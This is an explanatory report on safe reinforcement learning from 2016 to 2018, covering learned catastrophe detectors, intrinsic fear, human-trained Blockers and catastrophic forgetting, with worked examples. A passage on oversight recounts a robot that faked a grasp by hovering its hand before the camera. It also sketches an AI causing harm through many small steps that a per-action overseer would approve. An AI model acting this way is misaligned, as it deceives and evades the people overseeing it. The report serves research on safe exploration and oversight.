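# Learned Catastrophe Detectors and Human-Trained Blockers in Reinforcement Learning, 2016 to 2018

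## Why does a reinforcement learner keep repeating its worst mistakes?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error, guided by a numerical score. It suits problems where nobody can write down the right move for every situation but somebody can tell good results from bad ones. The program makes mistakes as it learns. It can lose ten thousand lives in a video game without harming anyone, but a program learning to drive a real car must not hit even one pedestrian. Between 2016 and 2018, several research groups tried to make such learning safer by training a second model to recognize danger and using its output to keep the learner out of danger.

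### A car that learns to drive

When a car's software learns to drive, the software is the *agent*, and everything it deals with (the car's body, the road, other people) is the *environment*. At each small time step, the agent receives a *state*, such as the camera image and the current speed, and picks an *action*, such as braking or steering left. The environment then returns a new state and a *reward*, a single number such as +1 for each metre of progress or −1,000 for hitting someone. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing an action in each state, and learning means changing the policy to collect more reward.

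Later rewards count too, but less than immediate ones. The quantity the agent tries to maximize is the *return*,

$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

where the *discount factor* $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a collision a hundred steps ahead weighs about −366 now instead of −1,000. A *Markov decision process* is the formal package of all this: the set of states, the set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action, the rewards and the discount factor. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action, and not on how the car got there.

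Most of the agents in this report are *model-free*. They never estimate the transition probabilities, so they cannot predict what an action will lead to. They learn by acting, observing the result and adjusting their behavior.

Q-learning is the classic way to do that. It keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the return that follows if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts as well as possible afterwards. Once the estimates are right, the best policy is simply to take the action with the highest one. After each step, in which the agent earned reward $r$ and arrived in state $s'$, the method moves $Q(s,a)$ toward the target

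$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a'),$$

the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. To keep discovering things, the agent usually also takes a random action with some small probability $\epsilon$.

A table with one cell per state and action is enough for a small maze, but no table can hold every possible camera image. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) replaced the table with a neural network, the deep Q-network or DQN, and trained it on games for the Atari 2600, a console that became a standard test bed. It takes in screen images and outputs one Q-value per action. Training on frames in sequence works poorly because successive frames are nearly identical, so the DQN stores its experiences in a *replay buffer* and trains on random batches of 32. The buffer held the most recent million frames out of ten million,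 and new experiences overwrote the oldest ones regardless of their importance. The researchers also clipped rewards so that every penalty became −1, which means a DQN driving a car could not distinguish a minor accident from a fatal one by its penalty.

Policy-gradient agents adjust the policy directly. Their network outputs a probability for each action, and training raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected and lowers the rest. *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Badia et al., 2016) introduced A3C, in which an actor chooses actions and a critic estimates how much return to expect from a state. The gap between the actual and the expected return, called the advantage, sets the size and direction of each update. Many copies of the agent play in parallel, which gives varied experience without a replay buffer. The only record of an old crash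 is therefore whatever trace remains in the network's weights.

### Telling danger from safety

In most of this work, the second model, which recognizes danger, is a *binary classifier*. It gives each state or action a score between 0 and 1 and flags those that score above a *threshold*. The detector can miss a catastrophe (a *false negative*) or flag a safe state or action (a *false positive*). Lowering the threshold trades false negatives for false positives. Suppose that among 10,000 actions the car proposes, ten would hit someone. A threshold of 0.5 might catch nine of the ten and stop 20 harmless actions, while 0.05 might catch all ten and stop 900 harmless ones.

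Google's teaching page *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* advises against the intuitive threshold of 0.5 when one kind of error is worse than the other, or when one class is rare. Both conditions usually hold for catastrophes. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) therefore accepted many false positives to have almost no false negatives. There is a limit to this, because an agent learns nothing if every action is blocked, as with a car that is kept safe by never being allowed to move.

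A classifier's accuracy also holds only for data similar to its training data. *Distributional shift* is a difference between the training data and the data a model later receives. In most machine learning, the shift happens because the world changes or someone deploys the model in a new place. A reinforcement learner causes the shift itself, because its policy determines which states it visits. In an example from the 2013 DQN paper, when the best-looking action is to move left, most of the training data comes from the left-hand side, and when that action switches to moving right, most of the data comes from the right. The shift affects both the detector and the agent's own network.

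### The crash has to come first

Saunders and colleagues argued that a model-free agent will not avoid a catastrophic action until it has tried that action or a similar one and received the bad reward. For example, a self-driving car trained this way would not link hitting a pedestrian to a penalty until after its first collision.

One collision is not enough to teach the agent to avoid the next. The A3C paper points out that in one-step Q-learning, a reward directly changes the value of only the state and action that produced it. After the first crash, the agent gives a low value to accelerating with a pedestrian one metre ahead. It still rates accelerating with a pedestrian ten metres ahead as fine until further updates carry the penalty back, step by step, to the moment when braking would have helped. Random exploration adds more mistakes. The 2013 DQN still took random actions a tenth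 of the time after its first million frames. William Saunders, first author of *Trial without Error*, said in an interview, *Q&A with William Saunders* (2020), that the agent must run people over "a large number of times" before it learns to stop.

Several methods can reduce this problem, but each has limits. Engineers can hard-code rules against specific dangers, which works if the dangers are few and all known in advance. The agent can make its mistakes in a simulator, but Saunders and colleagues considered accurate simulation of people infeasible for many tasks, and safety matters most in tasks that involve people. The agent can begin by imitating a careful human driver, but small departures from the human's behaviour may still be unsafe, and later trial-and-error training can bring the catastrophes back. A model-based agent, which learns how its environment works, might infer a danger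 it has never encountered, much as chemists avoid a substance that nobody has ever been exposed to. Saunders and colleagues listed this as a promising direction but did not test it.

### The lesson wears off

Suppose the developers accept the early crashes and train the car on a closed track, with dummies for pedestrians, penalizing its mistakes until it drives well. If the car stores its Q-values in a table, this more or less solves the problem. The cell for "accelerate toward a pedestrian" holds a very low number, and driving safely elsewhere doesn't change it.

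A neural network uses the same weights to compute the values of all states instead of storing each value in its own cell, so an update for one state can alter the output for another. In *catastrophic forgetting*, a network loses what it learned earlier when newer data no longer contain it. "Catastrophic" here describes the forgetting, not the outcome. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described the effect in 1989. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016) explains that networks forget because weights that mattered for an old task change to serve the current one.

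*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Gao and colleagues, 2016) describes how an agent that keeps learning can return to its worst mistakes. The agent first trains on data that include catastrophes and learns a safe policy. That policy then gathers new data in which catastrophes hardly occur, and training on the new data produces a policy that causes catastrophes again. These catastrophes enter the data, the agent relearns to avoid them, and the cycle can start over. Lipton and colleagues called this the *Sisyphean curse*, after the king in Greek myth who must forever push a boulder uphill only for it to roll back down.

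Once a learner stops crashing, crashes quickly become rare in its training data. Suppose a car crashes 1,000 times in its first million steps and then drives safely. If its replay buffer holds one million steps, it contains no crashes a million steps later. If the buffer never deletes anything, crashes make up one in 100,000 stored experiences after 100 million steps, and a random batch of 32 contains one about every 3,000 updates.

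This is why a large penalty alone may not last. A penalty affects the network only through the examples that contain it. Raising it from −1,000 to −1,000,000 increases the effect of each remaining example, but does nothing once there are no examples left. The ordinary reward may also encourage the mistake. Lipton and colleagues mention a vehicle that earns more for travelling faster. In the safe data, more speed always means more reward, and nothing shows the speed at which this stops being true. They saw DQNs relapse in this way even on a toy hill-climbing problem. In the game Pong, Saunders and colleagues traced the same behaviour to forgetting, though the penalty exceeded anything the agent could earn in an episode.

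Lipton and colleagues tried to prevent repeated crashes by replaying catastrophic states from memory more often, but they reported that this did no better than the plain DQN. They gave few details, so the result is weak evidence against replay in general.

Later experiments make the mechanism hard to doubt, though they measured performance, not catastrophes. In *On Catastrophic Interference in Atari 2600 Games*, Fedus, Ghosh and colleagues (2020) tested whether forgetting happens within a single game. They trained an agent until its score stopped rising, then started a copy from the point where the original had got stuck. The copy had separate weights, so its learning could not overwrite the skills needed to reach that point. With Rainbow, an improved DQN, the copy got further in 75% of the games, and the median gain was 25%. Doubling the original agent's training time gained only 3.3%, and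 doubling both its training time and the size of its network gained 7.4%. In some games, including Pong, learning about one stretch of play mostly helped with the others. This is in slight tension with the finding of Saunders and colleagues, but the two results are compatible because Saunders and colleagues used A3C, which has no replay buffer, and a danger that they had added to the game themselves.

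The problem persists in newer algorithms. Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated car on four kinds of parking space in turn, for 500,000 steps each. PPO, a newer policy-gradient method, lost the first skill as soon as the second task began. SAC, which has a replay buffer of a million steps, kept it until about step 1.25 million, by which time new data were overwriting the old. When the researchers mixed all four tasks throughout training, the agents did about as well on each as agents trained on that task alone, so the networks had enough capacity for all four tasks and lacked only the data. A standard countermeasure, which limits changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks, reduced PPO's forgetting only modestly. The average change in performance on earlier tasks went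 from −0.90 to −0.76 at best, where zero means no forgetting. The researchers switched the tasks in these experiments, whereas in the Sisyphean curse the agent's own success removes the old data without any signal that the task has changed.

### Two answers

In November 2016, Lipton and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, and Microsoft Research proposed the first answer, a method called *intrinsic fear*. It trains a separate fear model to estimate the probability that a catastrophe is near, and lowers the agent's reward as that estimate rises. Half of every batch used to train the fear model comes from a separate store of dangerous states, so these examples do not become rarer as the agent improves. This addresses the forgetting but not the first problem, because the fear model also learns from catastrophes that have already happened.

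The other answer is to block the action before it takes effect. Evans (2017) outlined a way to do this in *Human Preferences and Human Control for Reinforcement Learners*, a set of slides from January 2017. A human stops the agent's bad actions and gives a large negative reward, a classifier learns to recognize such actions, and the classifier then replaces the human. In the same month, *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, by Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, including Evans (2017), formalized *action pruning*, in which a human between the agent and the environment removes actions from the agent's choices. The experiments used a program in place of the human. In July 2017, Saunders and colleagues, again including Evans, used a real human overseer and trained a classifier, the Blocker, to imitate the overseer's decisions. They named the scheme *human intervention reinforcement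 learning*, or HIRL. The Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford centre that supported the work, compared the overseer to the safety driver in a self-driving car, who is ready to take the wheel.

In principle, blocking addresses both problems. The agent receives a penalty for proposing the action, but the collision never happens. If the agent later forgets and proposes it again, the Blocker can stop it again. The January 2017 slides already listed two difficulties: efficiency, or how much human time the classifier would need, and robust generalization, or whether it would recognize dangers that differed from its training examples.

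## What counts as a catastrophe, and who decides?

A classifier learns the distinction in its labels, so anyone who trains a catastrophe detector must first decide what to label. When a car hits a pedestrian, the label could go on the whole drive, the moment of impact, or the decision to accelerate just before it. Researchers made different choices between 2016 and 2018, and the choice affects how early a detector can give a warning and which catastrophes it can prevent.

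### Judging a whole episode

In *Learning with catastrophes* (2016), AI safety researcher Paul Christiano defined a catastrophe as an event so bad that people are unwilling to let it happen even once. One example was a self-driving car that accelerates to 65 mph in a residential area and hits a pedestrian. Christiano then built a general model around this definition.

The agent acts in a series of *episodes*, such as single drives. Each episode produces a *transcript*, the full record of what the agent observed and did, and a reward between 0 and 1. During training, an *oracle*, such as a quality analyst who reads the record, can judge whether any given transcript is catastrophic. The oracle can also judge invented transcripts, so training can begin before the first real drive, and the agent can in principle learn that a collision is unacceptable without ever having one.

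The oracle should call a transcript catastrophic only if the agent made a catastrophically bad decision and its observations were plausible, meaning that people have a right to expect the agent to handle them. The second condition matters because anyone can invent a transcript with implausible observations, such as a road turning to water.

The agent cannot consult the oracle while it acts in the real environment, because an analyst has no time to review each proposed action. The algorithm has failed if any real episode produces a catastrophic transcript. Christiano therefore measured performance with two numbers, the probability of failure and the total reward if no failure occurs. With a single score, enough reward could offset a catastrophe. For example, a car that earns +1 per metre and −1,000 for hitting someone would recover the loss by driving one kilometre.

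Reinforcement learning usually aims to match the best policy in some class. Christiano lowered this aim slightly, to matching the best policy that never makes a catastrophic decision. He assumed that some policies never produce a catastrophic transcript, whatever the environment ("nature") does. In a more lenient batch version, only catastrophes after training count. Intrinsic fear, which learns from catastrophes that have already happened, could at best satisfy the batch version.

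Christiano left practical algorithms as an open problem and only sketched ways to search for catastrophic transcripts in advance. In a comment on the essay's 2019 republication on the forum LessWrong, avturchin suggested training a separate network to predict the oracle's verdict, for use when there is no time to ask the oracle. Saunders and colleagues had already built something similar for single actions, the Blocker.

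### Bad luck or a bad decision?

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, objected in the same comments that the assumption that a never-catastrophic policy exists is stronger than it looks. Suppose the environment can do anything computable and the oracle judges only outcomes. Then for any observation the oracle would call catastrophic, such as a pedestrian lying injured in front of the car, some possible environment produces that observation whatever the car does. Every policy fails in that environment, even one that keeps the car parked, so no policy is safe in every possible environment. Shah saw two possible solutions, limiting what the environment can do or letting the oracle judge the agent's actions as well as the outcome.

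A commenter, rmoehn, replied that Christiano had already taken the second way, because the oracle sees actions and condemns only bad decisions. Shah knew this, and was asking what an oracle would need to be like to do that in practice. An oracle that judges decisions protects only against catastrophes that the agent could have foreseen, which is less than the essay seemed to promise. But rmoehn pointed out that an agent that had to prevent every catastrophe would spend much of its effort foreseeing and preventing them, and neglect its task. The two eventually agreed that the essay should have stated openly that the oracle must be able to decide when the agent is accountable.

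Judging decisions preserves the assumption but makes the labels much harder to learn. Two drives can end in identical collisions but need opposite labels, because only one driver could have seen the pedestrian. A detector that receives only the final camera image cannot distinguish the two drives.

### Labelling states or actions

Lipton and colleagues defined catastrophes without regard to fault. They assumed a set of states already known to be catastrophes, which a good policy should rarely or never visit. Their method needs only someone or something that can recognize such a state after the agent reaches it. In their Atari experiments, they counted every lost life as a catastrophe, so the game supplied the labels. In Seaquest, a diver who runs out of oxygen gets the same label as one who collides with a fish, whether or not the diver could have escaped.

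Shah's objection does not apply to this definition, which makes no claim about what happens in every possible environment. The definition is also weaker, because it uses "rarely" instead of "never". A label on the catastrophe itself gives no warning, so the fear model has to learn which earlier states tend to lead there. These are the *danger states*, from which a catastrophe is only a few steps away.

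Abel and colleagues labelled state-action pairs before the action took effect. In their example grid, reaching the goal gives a reward of +1 and falling into a lava pit gives -200. Standing next to the lava is acceptable, and so is moving right from most squares, but moving right from the square just left of the lava is catastrophic. The agent may still make ordinary mistakes while it learns. An action counts as catastrophic when its penalty is orders of magnitude larger than the penalty for those mistakes.

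Saunders and colleagues also labelled actions in advance, but dropped the reference to cost. They called an action catastrophic if the overseer deems it unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the start of training. For example, a car that is still learning may drive too slowly but must not hit a pedestrian. They deliberately left the concept without a formal definition so that the overseer's decisions would define it. People therefore don't have to write down every danger. In *Q&A with William Saunders*, Saunders said that in many situations it is easier to check whether an action is safe than to specify the best one.

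The drawback is that the Blocker learns to predict the overseer's decisions, including the mistaken ones. Dying in an Atari game harms no one, so Saunders and colleagues had to invent their catastrophes: moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and dying on the first level of Road Runner. The overseer had to label actions rather than these outcomes, which meant recognizing in the moment that an action was about to cause one.

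For the car and the pedestrian, the three choices look like this:

| What gets the label | Example | When the judge decides | What the learner must still work out |
|---|---|---|---|
| A whole transcript | The drive, if the car chose badly | During training, but never in the middle of a real episode | Which decision was the bad one |
| A state | The collision | After it has happened | Which earlier states lead to it |
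| A state and an action | Accelerating with a pedestrian ahead | Before the action takes effect | Which other combinations are just as dangerous |

Labelling real actions before they take effect means that a judge has to be present while the agent acts, which Christiano's model rules out. There is a mathematical reason why this is hard to avoid. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, studied an agent that can put a limited number of questions to a mentor. In each round $t$, its action has some probability $\mu_t$ of avoiding catastrophe, and its overall chance of avoiding one is the product

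$$\mu_1 \times \mu_2 \times \dots \times \mu_T.$$

Small risks compound quickly in such a product. An agent that is 99.9% safe in each of 1,000 rounds survives all of them only 37% of the time. Plaut and colleagues proved that, in general, any algorithm either asks the mentor constantly or is nearly guaranteed to cause a catastrophe. However, if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an ordinary learning algorithm could learn, the agent can ask less and less often and still end up almost as safe as the mentor. HIRL similarly relies on the hope that the overseer's decisions are simple enough to learn. Christiano's model avoids this problem differently, because its oracle can answer questions about invented situations beforehand.

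A yes-or-no label also leaves out how close the agent came to disaster. *Online Learning 2*, a response to Christiano that describes the researcher Jessica Taylor's idea, replaced the label with a degree of risk and let the developers set a very small tolerance for it. The agent may make catastrophic choices during a practice phase, where the choices are simulated or people only evaluate them. The model assumes that at least one available strategy carries no risk. Outside a simulation, though, the degree of risk is hard to determine. As *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) points out, nobody observes the true probability of a catastrophe, only whether one occurred. Someone judging only by outcomes would consider a car safe if it ran a red light and hit nobody.

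### When the last moment is too late

An overseer who blocks an action can only replace it with another, so blocking works only while a safe action is still available.

Saunders and colleagues called a catastrophe *locally avoidable* if the agent can avert it by changing course just before it happens. Pong is a simple table tennis video game in which each player moves a paddle up and down. Entering the forbidden zone at the bottom of the screen is locally avoidable, because the agent can still move the paddle up just before it enters. Losing a point is often *non-local*, because the paddle may be too far away to reach the ball when it is about to pass, and the critical error may have come hundreds of frames earlier.

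The same outcome can be local or non-local depending on speed. Abel and colleagues noted that a slow car can avoid an obstacle by braking at the last second, while a car with a lot of momentum cannot. *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* (2024) gives the example of a car travelling at 80 km/h one metre from the curb, which will hit the curb even under full braking. If the brakes slow the car by 8 metres per second every second, it needs about 31 metres to stop from 80 km/h, but only half a metre from 10 km/h. At 80 km/h, the car travels another 22 metres if a human overseer takes one second to react, so the overseer must recognize the danger at least 53 metres ahead. Saunders said in the interview that even safety drivers can find it difficult to notice a problem and intervene in time.

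*Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues, 2008) described such points of no return years before HIRL. It defined a step as *fatal* if its reward falls below a set threshold. A state is *supercritical* if no policy can guarantee that a fatal step will never follow. A state is *critical* if it is not supercritical but at least one of its actions is fatal or may lead to a supercritical state. All other states are safe.

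They tested their method on a simplified gas turbine with a fuel level $f$ between 0 and 1 and a level of "humming" $h$, a vibration that can damage the machine. At each step the controller can keep the fuel level or change it by 0.05. The humming and the reward then become

$$h_{t+1} = \max\left(2f_{t+1}h_t,\ \tfrac{f_{t+1}}{5}\right), \qquad r_t = 4f_{t+1}^2 - \left(\frac{h_{t+1} - f_{t+1}/5}{5}\right)^2,$$

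and a reward below −1 is fatal. Suppose the turbine has just reached $f = 0.9$ and $h = 5$. The reward for that step is about 2.3, roughly double the 1.17 that the best policy earns on average. But the state is already supercritical. Even if the controller cuts the fuel as fast as it can, the humming rises to 8.5 and then to 13.6, and the second of these steps has a reward of about −4.7. Keeping or raising the fuel level makes the humming worse. A Blocker that steps in at this point can choose any of the three actions without preventing the damage. It would have had to intervene earlier, when the reward looked excellent.

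Recent work still relies on this distinction. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) makes it a question of how far ahead one has to look. It assumes that some number of steps, $H^*$, is long enough for every irrecoverable state to end in a safety violation, so a perfect planner that looks that far ahead can avoid such states. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) describes methods that instead estimate a value for each state,

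$$V^*(s) = \min_\pi \max_t c(s_t),$$

where $c$ is zero or less in states that are safe at the moment. The formula takes the worst moment that lies ahead under each policy $\pi$ and picks the policy whose worst moment is mildest. If $V^*(s)$ is zero or less, there is still a way to stay safe.

HIRL's Blocker has only the overseer's labels, without a planner or such a value, so the overseer must look ahead. This is easy for locally avoidable catastrophes, because the overseer only has to see that a catastrophe is imminent and name an action that averts it, which takes no skill at the game. To prevent lost points in Pong, the overseer would have to find the move that made the point unwinnable, in a frame where nothing seems wrong. Often there is no such move, because each error only makes the loss somewhat more likely.

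Saunders and colleagues used only locally avoidable catastrophes in their experiments, so their results cannot show whether a Blocker could learn to prevent other catastrophes. They noted that driving involves both kinds and expected HIRL to be more useful for the locally avoidable ones.

A penalty can in principle discourage mistakes made long before the catastrophe, but only if the detector signals danger early enough. Lipton and colleagues saw this in Cart-Pole, a task in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. In their unsuccessful runs, the fear model signalled danger only in the last five moves before a catastrophe, too late for the agent to recover.

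### Catastrophes that look harmless

All these labels depend on a judge who can recognize a catastrophe. Christiano thought a human could judge weak AI systems but not powerful ones, whose actions might look inoffensive even when catastrophic. For powerful systems, he proposed a team of humans and AI systems that is more competent than the system being trained. The team would also need a solution to the *informed oversight problem*, the problem of giving an overseer enough insight into how a system chose an action to evaluate that action properly.

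Even simple systems can mislead a human judge. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences*, a 2017 post on training agents from people's feedback, describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but learned to hold its hand in the camera's line of sight, which looked like a successful grasp on video. Because the researchers noticed this, they were able to solve this particular problem by adding visual cues to the image.

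People can also check carefully and still miss the problem. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants oversaw AI agents whose work sometimes contained silent defects. The participants ran tests and inspected outputs, but did not produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed the defects. They were about equally confident on every task, although their success at finding defects varied substantially. The defects were not catastrophes, and people might look harder if lives were at stake, but the result suggests that an overseer's confidence is a poor guide to the quality of the labels.

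A Blocker trained on such labels would inherit the overseer's blind spots. HIRL's usual check would not reveal them, because it tests the Blocker on examples the same overseer labelled. If the overseer approved a disastrous action because it looked harmless, the test counts the Blocker as correct for approving it too.

One response is to replace case-by-case human judgment with categories chosen in advance. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to rely on users to approve its actions. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, an August 2026 announcement, describes a classifier that now checks each action on several of the company's plans. It looks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. The check no longer depends on a user's attention, but someone still has to recognize which actions fall into those categories.

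Some harm may come from many actions combined rather than from any single one. In *Low stakes alignment*, a later essay, Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change has to happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days. An AI system could still do enormous damage there through a thousand small steps if people did not understand what it was doing. An overseer who judges one action at a time might approve every step. A judge of whole transcripts would be more likely to notice the damage, provided that the transcript covered enough of those days and the judge understood the steps' combined effect.

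## How does a learned penalty for danger, called intrinsic fear, work?

Intrinsic fear trains a detector, the *fear model*, on the moves that led up to each catastrophe. Lipton and colleagues built the method on the DQN and added the fear model as a second network. The program multiplies the fear model's estimate of the danger by a constant and subtracts the result from the agent's reward, so the agent loses reward for approaching danger even when no catastrophe follows. This is a form of *reward shaping*, which means changing an agent's reward to steer what it learns.

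### Sorting states into dangerous and safe

When a catastrophe happens, the program labels the earlier states itself. A setting called the *fear radius* determines how many moves before a catastrophe count as dangerous. Suppose an episode ends in a catastrophe on move 200 and the fear radius is 5. The last five states go into a *danger buffer* with the label 1, and the 195 before them go into a *safe buffer* with the label 0. If the episode is shorter than the radius, every state in it counts as dangerous.

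The agent and the fear model learn at the same time. Each move involves four steps:

1. The agent takes the action with the highest Q-value, or occasionally a random one, and the program stores the result in the DQN's ordinary replay buffer.
2. If the result is a catastrophe, the program sorts the episode's states into the danger and safe buffers.
3. The DQN trains on a random batch from the replay buffer, with the fear penalty subtracted from each target.
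4. The fear model trains on a batch that comes half from the danger buffer and half from the safe buffer.

The half-and-half batches keep dangerous examples from becoming rare, but they inflate the fear model's output. Only 2.5% of the states in the 200-move episode are dangerous, yet they make up half of the training data. If the fear model learns this mixture perfectly, a score of 0.9 means the odds that a state is dangerous are 9 to 1 in the balanced data. The odds in the actual episode are 5/195 times as large, which gives a probability of about 19%. The score is therefore more a cautious warning level than a true probability.

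The labels are also rough, because a state counts as dangerous if a catastrophe followed, whether or not the agent could still have escaped. The same state can enter the danger buffer after one episode and the safe buffer after another, so the fear model learns a score in between. States enter the buffers only after a catastrophe, so an agent that stops having catastrophes also stops supplying new examples. The fear model keeps training on the old ones, which may look nothing like the states the improved agent now visits.

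### Subtracting fear from the reward

In ordinary Q-learning, the target for a move is its reward plus the value of the best next action. Intrinsic fear lowers this target to

$$y = r + \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - \lambda F(s'),$$

where $F(s')$ is the fear model's score for the state the agent has just reached, and the *fear factor* $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. (This form leaves out the discount factor to keep the numbers simple.)

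Suppose a robot can step toward a cliff edge or away from it. Either step earns a reward of 0.8. The step toward the edge leads to a state with a value of 30 and a fear score of 0.9, and the step away leads to a state with a value of 29.5 and a fear score of 0.02.

| Fear factor | Target for stepping toward the edge | Target for stepping away |
|---|---|---|
| No fear | 0.8 + 30 = 30.8 | 0.8 + 29.5 = 30.3 |
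| λ = 40 | 30.8 − 36 = −5.2 | 30.3 − 0.8 = 29.5 |
| λ = 0.5 | 30.8 − 0.45 = 30.35 | 30.3 − 0.01 = 30.29 |

Without the fear penalty, the robot learns to approach the edge. With a fear factor λ of 40, which Lipton and colleagues used on their hill-climbing problem, it learns to stay well away. With λ = 0.5, which they used in Atari games, approaching the edge still has a slightly higher learned value. The fear factor has to be large compared with what the agent can gain by taking the risk. In this example, the robot's choice changes once λ exceeds about 0.57.

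If a move ends in the catastrophe itself, there is no next value, so the target is $r - \lambda$, here −39.2. A plain DQN would use 0.8, because it adds no penalty for falling, and the agent loses only the reward it would otherwise have earned later.

An untrained fear model gives meaningless scores, so λ starts at zero and rises linearly to its full value. On the hill-climbing problem, the rise took 1,000 steps. Halfway through, λ would be 20, and the target for stepping toward the edge would be 12.8.

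The program recalculates the fear penalty for every move in every batch, using a model with its own store of dangerous examples. The fear penalty therefore remains after the stored falls leave the replay buffer, while an ordinary penalty disappears with them. If the agent forgets about the cliff and drifts toward it, the agent gets the penalty on its first steps into danger and may relearn before it falls.

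The DQN can still forget what it learned about danger, even with intrinsic fear. While the agent stays far from the edge, its replay buffer eventually contains no moves near the edge, so no update applies the penalty there and the DQN's values for those states can get worse. When the agent next approaches the edge, intrinsic fear can help it avoid a catastrophe if it relearns quickly enough.

### A hill and a pole

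Lipton and colleagues designed a game called Adventure Seeker to be easy for a person and hard for a DQN. The player stands on a hill that slopes upward to the right, at a position between 0 and 1. Each move left or right changes the position by 0.01, plus random noise of about the same size. The reward for each move equals the position, so it is larger higher up the hill. But a player who goes past 1 falls off, which ends the episode and counts as a catastrophe. Each episode starts at a random position between 0.25 and 0.75.

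A player can solve the game almost perfectly by moving left when above 0.9 and right when below it. This earns about 0.9 per move. Each time the player passes 0.9, there is less than a one-in-a-million chance that noise carries it over the edge before it gets back below 0.9. A DQN also learns to avoid the edge at first. But as training continues, higher positions have always brought more reward in its recent experience, so it ends up moving right in every position and starts falling again.

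With a fear radius of 5 and λ = 40, every agent with intrinsic fear stopped falling within 14 runs of the game. Five moves are enough warning in this game because the player can turn back at almost any point.

Cart-Pole needed earlier warnings. The agent earns 1 for every move it survives, and an episode ends badly if the pole falls to the left or right or the cart runs off either side of the track. Lipton and colleagues first tried a radius of 5. Some agents survived for millions of moves, but others kept failing because the warnings came too late. The fear model often gave scores between 0.1 and 0.5 in the better runs, and the researchers suspected that these intermediate warnings helped the DQN to learn. They then increased the radius to 20. In the standard version of Cart-Pole, where a move lasts 0.02 seconds, this raised the warning time from 0.1 to 0.4 seconds.

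With these settings, the agents with intrinsic fear did far better in both environments than otherwise identical DQNs. But someone had to choose the radius for each task, and in Cart-Pole the researchers found a suitable one only after watching agents fail. A radius can also be too large. An untrained agent typically drops the pole after about 20 moves, so with a radius of 20 nearly every early state counts as dangerous.

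Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2022) explained in *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* why no single fear radius fits every task. In their example, every available action in a chain of states leads to the next state, and the last state is unsafe. The mistake is the action that led into the chain, however long the chain is. A fear radius shorter than the chain gives the warning too late, while a longer one also marks harmless states from before the mistake. Shperberg and colleagues avoided the problem by assuming that the agent learns which action was to blame, for example from experts who investigate the accident.

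### Was it the fear model that helped?

Unlike the plain DQNs, the agents with intrinsic fear had a fear model and received a large penalty for the catastrophe itself. A plain DQN with the same catastrophe penalty would be the natural comparison for separating these two effects.

Lipton and colleagues tested replaying catastrophic states more often as an alternative to their method, but it did not help. They concluded that a danger zone seemed to be necessary. A plausible reason is that replaying a fall directly corrects only the value of the last move before it, while a fear model with a radius of 20 penalizes the last 20 moves.

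Other researchers have had more success with memory. *Look Before You Leap* (2021) describes an agent that keeps safe and unsafe experiences in separate replay buffers and trains on the unsafe ones more often than they occur. According to the paper, this reduces catastrophic forgetting. But the agent also has a learned model of its environment that lets it foresee catastrophes and correct its policy in advance, so its safety cannot be credited to the buffers alone. A learned model does not prevent forgetting by itself. In the parking experiments by Nolle and colleagues, Drama, an agent with such a model, lost its first parking skill after the task changed.

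The idea that agents repeat mistakes because they forget has stronger support. Saunders and colleagues tested it in Pong with A3C, which picks actions at random according to learned probabilities, so an agent could repeat a mistake by chance without having forgotten anything. They therefore varied both the randomness of the policy and the learning rate, which sets how much each update changes the network. The agent attempted fewer catastrophic actions only when they set the learning rate to zero. The repeated mistakes thus came from continued learning, as Lipton and colleagues had supposed for the DQN.

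### The price of caution

The 2016 paper had no theorems and covered experiments on only the two toy problems. Lipton and colleagues presented it at a workshop that December. Krakovna (2016), in *AI Safety Highlights from NIPS 2016*, listed it as one of two notable papers on safe exploration and thanked Lipton for feedback on the post. In the paper, Lipton and colleagues left open how to formalize danger, in which environments the method would work, and when it would fail. The 2018 version, whose authors were partly different, added two theorems and experiments on three Atari games.

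Some kinds of reward shaping provably leave the best policy unchanged. Intrinsic fear can change it, because an agent may earn less by avoiding danger than by working close to it. The first theorem limits this loss. Let $\eta(\pi)$ be the average reward per step that a policy $\pi$ earns, with every reward between 0 and 1. Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy without fear and $\tilde\pi$ the best policy with a perfect fear model. If $\pi^*$ spends at most a share $\varepsilon$ of its time in danger states, then

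$$\eta(\tilde\pi) \ge \eta(\pi^*) - \lambda\varepsilon.$$

The proof starts with an agent that follows $\pi^*$ under the fear penalty. The agent loses at most λ in each danger state, or at most λε per step on average. Since $\tilde\pi$ is the best policy under the penalty, it must earn at least as much as $\pi^*$ does after penalties. Penalties only lower reward, so $\tilde\pi$ must earn at least that much before penalties too.

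How much the guarantee is worth depends on λ:

| Share of time the best policy spends in danger | Maximum loss per step, λ = 0.5 | Maximum loss per step, λ = 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step in 10,000 | 0.00005 | 0.004 |
| 1 step in 100 | 0.005 | 0.4 |
| 1 step in 40 | 0.0125 | 1 |
| 1 step in 5 | 0.1 | 8 |

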